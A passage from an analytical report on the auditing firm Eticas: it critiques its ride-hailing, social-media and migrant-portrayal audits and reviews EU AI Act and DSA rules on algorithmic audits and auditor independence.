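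The authority's main reason was that similar behaviour is not evidence of an infringement if it has a reasonable explanation, such as companies adapting to competitors' earlier moves or to the same economic conditions. It added that the three apps calculate prices differently, and that drivers can sometimes charge less than the platform's price.

It then examined actual fares from a sample of eight trips in April 2023, supplied by one of the complainants. It used these instead of the audit's fares, and observed that the apps quoted different prices for the same journey at the same time. For one trip to Madrid airport, Bolt quoted €23.10, Cabify €39 and Uber €55.10.

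The first reason is a good answer to the audit, but the eight fares are not, because two companies can charge different amounts at every moment and still raise and lower their prices in step. The CNMC had the document but never discusses the audit's correlations. As far as the published decision shows, it also did not run the tests the auditors had left out, so whether the algorithms coordinate remains open.

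This time the CNMC addressed Canedo's question. It accepted that each platform sets prices for drivers who might otherwise compete, but considered this necessary and proportionate for a service that has to quote passengers a price immediately.

Taxi Project also alleged that the apps were charging less than an efficient operator's costs to drive taxis out of the market. The authority saw no evidence of this and pointed out that the apps were sometimes more expensive than taxis. The allegation shows that the partner's interest differed from the passenger's. A cartel normally raises prices, which hurts passengers but helps competitors outside it. Eticas writes that coordination between the apps harms taxis but doesn't explain how. That would be true mainly if the coordinated fares were too low.

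The complainants had two months to challenge the decision in the Audiencia Nacional, a national court. No appeal or later ruling appears to have been reported.

### Drivers, absences and tips

For the second question, Eticas interviewed drivers who worked for Uber and Cabify, and one manager at a company that owns a fleet of licensed cars. Eticas does not give the number of drivers, so readers can't tell whether "consistently reported" refers to a few drivers or many.

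The interviews still help show who decides what. Most drivers in Spain are employees of fleet companies, which hold the vehicle licences. The app matches cars with passengers, calculates drivers' scores and can lock a driver out for a day or indefinitely after too many cancellations or complaints. The fleet company sets the hours and the rules on tips, and its managers assign shifts and impose punishments. One manager said that drivers who miss their earnings targets may get worse cars or less profitable areas, which makes the next target harder to reach. Drivers with a grievance may not know whether the app or the fleet company is responsible.

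Some of the evidence is firmer because it comes from screenshots. Uber's app asks drivers to choose a reason when they cancel a trip, but doesn't indicate which ones count as justified. Cabify's app doesn't ask for a reason, and one driver said it allows only two cancellations in 24 hours. Cabify's app for fleet managers shows an internal score that is separate from passengers' ratings. Drivers with similar hours and earnings had different scores, so something else must affect the scores.

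Eticas suspects that platform algorithms in Spain penalise workers for absences, including legally protected ones such as sick leave. It had in mind a Bologna court's finding that Deliveroo's algorithm penalised riders for such absences, but it did not show that the same thing happens in Spain. In the audit's conclusions, Eticas writes that the use of algorithms "can lead to" discrimination over protected absences, but on the web page it writes that the lack of transparency is "leading to" it.

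The better-supported finding is that drivers don't know how the scores work. Since 2021 Spanish law has given workers the right to be informed of the rules behind algorithms that affect their working conditions, but the drivers Eticas met did not seem to have benefited much.

The managers' app shows the tip for each ride, but payslips combine wages, bonuses and tips in a single amount, so drivers can't check whether they have received all their tips. The fleet manager said that some companies don't pass on any tips.

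On its web page, Eticas gives the headline figure "40% of tips are kept by Uber", but the audit did not find this. The figure comes from the audit's background section, which describes a class action that Uber passengers launched in San Francisco in 2014. They alleged that Uber kept about 40% of tips, and the case ended in a settlement. The audit's Spanish interviewees pointed to the fleet companies as much as to the apps.

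### Are fares higher in poor neighbourhoods?

Eticas had planned to answer the third question by crowdsourcing. In June 2022 it asked Uber passengers in Madrid to request their trip data from the company and donate it, but the procedure was awkward and too few passengers took part. Eticas instead used 20 routes in Madrid and Málaga, one of about 2 km and one of about 4 km in each of ten neighbourhoods. Four of the neighbourhoods were poor, two were in the middle and four were rich. The published table gives one fare per app for each route but does not give the time of day.

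Eticas correlated the price per kilometre with the neighbourhood's median income and reports r = −0.11 for Uber, −0.37 for Cabify and −0.27 for Bolt. A negative value means that the price per kilometre tended to be higher in poorer neighbourhoods. Eticas describes all three correlations as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.009, 0.001 and 0.002 respectively.

Those p-values can't be right. With 20 routes, correlations of this size have p-values of about 0.64, 0.11 and 0.25, all well above the 5% threshold. The coefficients are also slightly off. Recalculating them from the fares in Eticas's table gives about −0.07, −0.30 and −0.26.

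Most of the remaining correlation comes from one poor neighbourhood in the north of Málaga. Cabify quoted €12.48 for both routes there, compared with €4.50 to €5.80 everywhere else, and Bolt quoted €18.60 for one of them. Without those two routes, the correlation weakens to about −0.13 for Cabify and −0.05 for Bolt. These may have been ordinary surge prices at a busy moment, and repeating the requests over a few days would have shown whether they were.

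Price per kilometre was also a poor measure for such short trips. Cabify charged exactly €5.50 on nine of the 20 routes, whether they were 2 km or 4 km long, which looks like a minimum fare. On those routes, the price per kilometre mostly reflects the length of the trip.

Eticas calls the analysis exploratory and acknowledges that the sample is small, but some of its claims are less cautious. According to Brave New Europe, Galdon-Clavell said at the launch that someone from a low-income neighbourhood who took a car to hospital would pay more than someone from a wealthy one. The audit's conclusions single out Uber, even though it has the weakest correlation of the three. The headline figure on the web page is 0.37, which is Cabify's coefficient without its minus sign, but the text again blames Uber.

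The hypothesis is reasonable. Eticas cites Pandey and Caliskan (2021), who found higher ride-hailing fares in neighbourhoods with more poverty and larger non-white populations. But there is too little data from Madrid and Málaga to show whether the hypothesis holds there. A program like the one Taxi Project used for the pricing part could have collected enough.

### Migrants on YouTube and TikTok

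The two social media audits were part of the EU-funded project Re:framing Migrants in the European Media. No competitor of the platforms took part, and one audit's main finding was little difference between accounts.

For YouTube, Eticas studied video thumbnails because analysing whole videos would have taken too long. According to the Eticas Foundation guide, Eticas scraped the most-watched videos worldwide for "migrants" and "refugees", then the top 100 recommendations for "migrants" with its location set to Canada and to the United Kingdom. It also compared the top 100 recommendations for two sock puppets, one posing as a migrant and the other not. At an event in Madrid, it showed early results to people with a migrant background, who found the portrayal of migrants victimising.

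The thumbnails looked much the same in every setting. Re:framing Migrants' *Portrayal of Migrants on YouTube* describes them as showing anonymous masses without recognisable faces, mostly non-white adult men, often with armed forces present. This is a fair use of scraping, and it captures what someone searching for the topic would see.

The audit provides much less evidence about YouTube's algorithm. The people who upload videos generally choose the thumbnails, and news organisations have long illustrated migration with crowds and border fences. If most of the available videos look like this, an unbiased search tool would return the same pictures. To show that the algorithm favours such images, Eticas would have had to compare the recommended videos with the ones YouTube could have recommended, which is hard to do without data from the company. The project's claim that YouTube "rewards xenophobic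 narratives" has even less support, since a thumbnail of a crowded boat may belong to a sympathetic documentary.

The full YouTube audit is also a better source than the foundation's web page about it. The first finding on that page, *Auditing YouTube. Social media's treatment of migrants*, is a passage about TikTok, apparently copied from the page on the other audit.

Eticas audited TikTok around the 2022 American midterm elections. It created nine sock-puppet accounts, one for each combination of three attitudes to migration (positive, negative and neutral) and three kinds of city (Democratic, Republican and mixed). A bot trained each account by watching, liking and sharing videos with political messages about migration. Between 8 October and 1 December, Eticas repeatedly scraped the first 20 videos on each account's "For You" feed, which TikTok's algorithm selects. The scrapes took place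 before, during and after the election and collected 1,620 videos, or 180 per account.

The feeds hardly differed by attitude or place, and contained almost no politics. Eticas' *Auditing TikTok. Social media's treatment of migrants* reports that 0.6% of recommendations to the anti-migrant profile had a political message. If that profile covers three accounts with 180 videos each, that is about three videos out of 540. Eticas concluded that TikTok personalised political content only weakly and concentrated on entertainment.

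A null result like this can rule out a large effect. If the anti-migrant accounts had fallen into a "rabbit hole", with hostile videos about migrants filling a third of their feed, Eticas would have seen it. But three videos in 540 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.6%, and the real uncertainty is wider because videos in the same feed are not independent. One profile could therefore have received several times as many political videos as another without the audit detecting it. Eticas also used only one account for each combination, so it could not separate the effect of an attitude from the peculiarities of a single account.

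The training may also have failed. Eticas used TikTok's browser version, although most people use the app, and the platform may have recognised the bot or given its likes little weight. Eticas could easily have checked this by training a tenth account on something harmless, such as baking. If that account's feed had filled with baking videos, the absence of politics in the other nine would be much more informative.

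Later researchers worked on a different scale. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 sock-puppet experiments in three states and found systematic differences in the partisan content that Democratic and Republican accounts received. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, used about 200 accounts and more than 217,000 videos to study how the feed responds to an interest in politics. Neither study refutes Eticas, because both concern another election and politics in general rather than migration. TikTok may also have changed its algorithm in the two years between them and the Eticas audit.

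## What Eticas has argued and changed in European AI rules

Spain's Interior Ministry could turn down a free audit of VioGén because no law required it to accept one. Galdon-Clavell thinks independent audits should be mandatory for systems with a large effect on people's lives, auditors should examine the whole system in use, and the public should see the results. EU law has moved partway towards this, mostly through weaker requirements, but little of that change can be traced to Eticas.

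### Galdon-Clavell's position

In Dawson's *From Audit to Insurance* (2026), an interview for the AI insurer Armilla, Galdon-Clavell argues that developers do most of their safety work too early to see how a system affects people. A system with clean data and a good model can still lead to harm once someone adapts it or uses it for something else. She wants auditors to measure the effects at that point and report them to the developers.

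She also wants standards to include numbers, and mentions two measures that Eticas uses. The first is that a system's results should be as close as possible to proportional to the population it affects, whether it screens job applicants or looks for cancer. The second, which Eticas has suggested for language models in education, is that undetected harm or drift should stay below 2%.

Both benchmarks need more work. Suppose a disease affects 200 people in one group of 10,000 and 100 in another group of the same size. A perfect test would refer exactly those people. A proportional test would refer equal numbers from each group, so it would have to miss patients in the first or refer healthy people in the second. The 2% limit is easier to defend, but she doesn't say whether it means 2% of all conversations or 2% of the harmful ones. If it means all conversations, an auditor who checked about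 150 at random and found no missed harm could be 95% confident that the system met the limit.

Her earlier comparisons imply that audits should be a legal duty. In late 2023 she said that people should no more accept unaudited AI than vaccines without clinical trials, according to IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*. Ashoka features an interview titled *Make Algorithmic Audits As Ubiquitous As Seatbelts*. In 2026 she put less weight on the law. She told Dawson that companies are starting to treat AI as a business risk instead of a compliance problem, and welcomed the change. She also called many current regulatory efforts a waste of time and money, because nobody measures the effects of the systems they cover.

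### What EU law requires, and when

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include policing, hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

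The Digital Services Act (DSA) has separate rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Rule | Who does what | Applies | What an uninvited auditor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, conformity assessment (Articles 16 and 43) | The provider usually checks its own high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | No access |
| AI Act, fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies assess a high-risk system before first using it | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | No access |
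| AI Act, rights authorities (Article 77) | Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation | Since 2 August 2026 | An authority that may follow up its findings |
| AI Act, complaints (Article 85) | Anyone can report a suspected infringement | Since 2 August 2026 | A regulator to complain to |
| DSA, yearly audit (Article 37) | An independent firm, which the platform pays, checks its compliance | Since 2023 for the first platforms | A published report, possibly with redactions |
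| DSA, data access (Article 40) | Researchers who meet the conditions can obtain data | Public data since 2023, internal data since October 2025 | Access, if it qualifies |

Conformity assessment is furthest from what Galdon-Clavell wants. In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, the provider examines its own documentation and quality-management system, and it doesn't have to publish either. In the eighth, biometrics, some systems need an outside assessor. Providers also register their systems in an EU database, but police systems go into a section that only authorities can read.

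The impact assessment is closer to her idea of looking at a system in its setting. The organisation using the system has to describe who may be affected, what harm they could suffer and how people will oversee the system. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but no independent auditor has to check them. Zurich would probably have to do such an assessment for Azul, because Annex III covers the pricing of life insurance.

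The powers of rights authorities may be the most useful part of the Act for an adversarial auditor. The 2026 amendment requires these authorities to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or user if necessary. If the documents are not enough, the rights authorities can ask for tests of the system, a power that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, covers in its study of the Act. A well-supported finding from an outside audit would be a good reason to ask. For now, there may be few documents to obtain, because providers do not yet have to produce most of them.

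The right to complain has the same limitation until the high-risk duties apply. The regulator must take complaints into account, but it does not have to let the complainant see the system.

The DSA has stricter rules on auditor independence. It bars an audit firm that has sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, limits how many years a firm can audit the same platform, and forbids fees that depend on the result. The audit covers the platform's compliance with the DSA, including how the platform deals with risks to society, so it doesn't necessarily test a particular algorithm for bias.

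Article 40 comes closest to a right of access for outsiders. Researchers from non-profit organisations can ask for publicly accessible data, but to get internal data, researchers must belong to a research organisation and be approved by a national regulator. Both groups must study risks to society, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. The Eticas Foundation might qualify for the public data, although the staff it shares with Eticas Tech could raise questions about its commercial independence. Internal data could show which videos YouTube had available to recommend, the comparison missing from Eticas's audit.

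None of this helps with Uber, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that its service was transport rather than an online intermediary. The taxi association Élite Taxi had brought the case.

An uninvited auditor therefore has no general right of access under either law. Researchers who meet the DSA's conditions can get data from the largest platforms, but neither law would have required the Interior Ministry to give Eticas access to VioGén.

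### Does the AI Act cover VioGén?

Annex III lists tools that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén fits this description, but the list applies only to AI systems, and VioGén may not be one.

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025 also exclude basic data processing and simple prediction methods.

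VioGén adds up fixed weights and compares the sum with fixed thresholds. If experts chose all the weights, this looks like a set of human rules. If the developers estimated them from past cases, the argument that the system infers is stronger, because inference during development counts under the guidelines. But under the same guidelines, linear and logistic regression, two standard ways of estimating such weights, can fall outside the definition.

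The best counterargument is that AI does not have to involve machine learning. The guidelines include expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded. The European Union also gave "expert and knowledge-based systems" their own code in its 2026 list for outside assessors, though that list only sorts AI systems into types without defining them.

VioGén as Eticas described it seems closer to the systems the Act excludes, but a court could decide otherwise. Excluding it would be odd, because a simple weighted form could fall outside the Act while a machine-learning model that did the same job for the same women would be high-risk. Galdon-Clavell's method avoids this problem because it covers systems that make decisions about people, whether they use machine learning or classic computing.

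Even if VioGén is an AI system, the ministry may have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the duties for high-risk systems. For systems already in use, these duties generally apply only after a significant change in design, but systems for public authorities must comply by that date in any case. The duties would apply at once if the ministry's new risk protocol changed the design significantly and came into use after 2 December 2027. If the protocol came into use earlier, the ministry could wait until 2030.

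The ministry would then probably be both provider and user, so it would assess its own system.

### The checklist for data protection authorities

Galdon-Clavell's best-documented work in European institutions is a project for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing*, the Spanish authority initiated the project and she completed it in February 2023. Besides a checklist, she proposed AI leaflets and "algo-scores".

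Galdon-Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) sets out the stages of an internal audit. The audit begins with a model card, which summarizes the system's purpose, training data, variables and effects on protected groups. The auditor also records which documents exist, such as impact assessments and data-sharing agreements.

The next stage is a system map, which shows how the model fits into the software and how people use its output to make decisions. The auditor asks who is responsible for each part, whether the organisation considered other options, and when it should not use the system.

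The auditor then looks for bias at eight points, from how data represent the world to how decisions affect it. Automation bias, for example, can arise when staff base a decision on a prediction without questioning it.

For the bias tests, she recommends starting with the difference between two groups' rates, p1 − p2, and their ratio, p1 / p2. In the VioGén audit, recall was 1.68 times as high for women with children as for women without, which is clearer than Eticas's headline figure of 44%.

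The last stage is an optional adversarial audit. Galdon-Clavell highly recommends one for high-risk systems after launch, because some harms appear only in use and the audit can show whether the developers gave the auditor accurate information. She also says one can stand alone when regulators or affected communities have no access to the system.

Galdon-Clavell wants every audit to end in a public report with a plan for follow-up audits, but she would let a more detailed internal report stay private.

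Much of the checklist consists of questions for data protection inspectors, with references to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Spanish authority had already published audit requirements for AI in January 2021, according to EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers. The influence may therefore have been mutual.

The checklist has no legal force, and the EDPB states that it did not produce the document and does not necessarily share the author's views. However, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran presented it as guidance from the Board in *EDPB Checklist for AI Auditing and GDPR*.

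The AI Act does not require the leaflets or the algo-scores. The leaflets would give people essential information about a system, like the leaflet in a box of medicine. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB AI auditing project to evaluate GDPR compliance of AI systems* explains that the algo-scores would rate systems on governance, on fairness and performance, and on monitoring after launch.

### Other traces of influence

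The timing makes it unlikely that Eticas's audits shaped the main rules. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, already listed police tools that assess the risk to potential victims and let most providers assess themselves. Eticas published its VioGén audit a year later. The EDPB released the checklist on 27 June 2024, according to its *Artificial intelligence* page, two weeks after the date of the final Act.

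No Eticas submission on the AI Act appears to be public, and no EU law or guideline appears to cite its audits. Eticas may have had influence through meetings or joint campaigns, but that would be hard to verify. Other groups' contributions are easier to trace. The Greek organisation Homo Digitalis, for example, describes the examples of AI systems it sent to the Commission for its guidelines on high-risk classification. In Spain, the ride-hailing audit is in the competition authority's file, but the authority did not open a case.

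The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors has had more visible results, though for the profession rather than the law. IAPP reported in 2023 that Galdon-Clavell and others had held meetings in Barcelona and Brussels, where policymakers encouraged them to create a body that policymakers could consult. The association planned to certify auditors and eventually investigate members who broke its standards.

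In June 2025 Eticas supported a conference at the Seville site of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Stanford University's *Stanford AI Auditing Conference* (2025) lists Galdon-Clavell and the centre's head among those giving the opening remarks. European officials were willing to host the discussion, but this doesn't show that they adopted its conclusions.

Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs, says Eticas "forged the development of a new market" in digital ethics and trustworthy AI. Ashoka gives no figures to support this, and large consultancies also entered the market.

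### Audit-washing and the auditor's interests

Compulsory audits could make matters worse if they are poor. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which Goodman and Trehu (2023) developed into the law review article *Algorithmic Auditing*, warns of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an inadequate audit to claim that it meets its obligations. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that suggested Google was complying perfectly while courts were ruling against the company.

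Galdon-Clavell's answer is to publish the results, repeat the audit and check the developer's information from outside. These are sensible safeguards, but publication alone does not force a company to change. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors published a highly critical 89-page report in 2020. The company promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals, and nobody could compel it to keep that promise.

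There is also little agreement on who may call themselves an auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work, and concluded that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) noted that the DSA had rules on auditors' eligibility but criticised the AI Act for having no rules on their independence. The final Act requires outside assessors to be independent, but this has little effect where providers assess themselves.

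In A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), the auditors who met in Seville admit that their field lacks definitions, qualifications, methods and benchmarks. They promise to develop a "minimum viable audit" for different uses. Farley and Lansang (2025) go further in *AI Auditing*, arguing for compulsory audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight. In the United States, the researcher Deborah Raji has proposed an independent board to certify auditors and set standards, and better legal access for outsiders, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*.

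Government oversight seems necessary because auditors have an interest in the outcome. Eticas would gain customers if the law required audits. A vice-president of A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, leads the group that wrote the auditors' association's body of knowledge. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, objects to private auditors dictating the standards for bias tests and wants society to help set them, as its staff explain in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Arien Voogt from Algorithm Audit*. Eticas's 2% benchmark is the kind of standard they mean.

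A financial interest doesn't make the argument for audits wrong, and someone has to be paid to do them. The link with insurance may help, because an insurer loses money if an auditor overlooks a costly defect. But insurance only covers harm that leads to a claim, and many people never make one because they don't know an algorithm affected them.

A more specific conflict of interest arises from the work itself, because Galdon-Clavell's checklist has auditors propose solutions, monitor their implementation and report on the results. She contrasts this with the role of financial auditors. Eticas also sells monitoring software. An auditor who designed a fix has a reason to find that it worked, so a different firm should carry out the follow-up audit.
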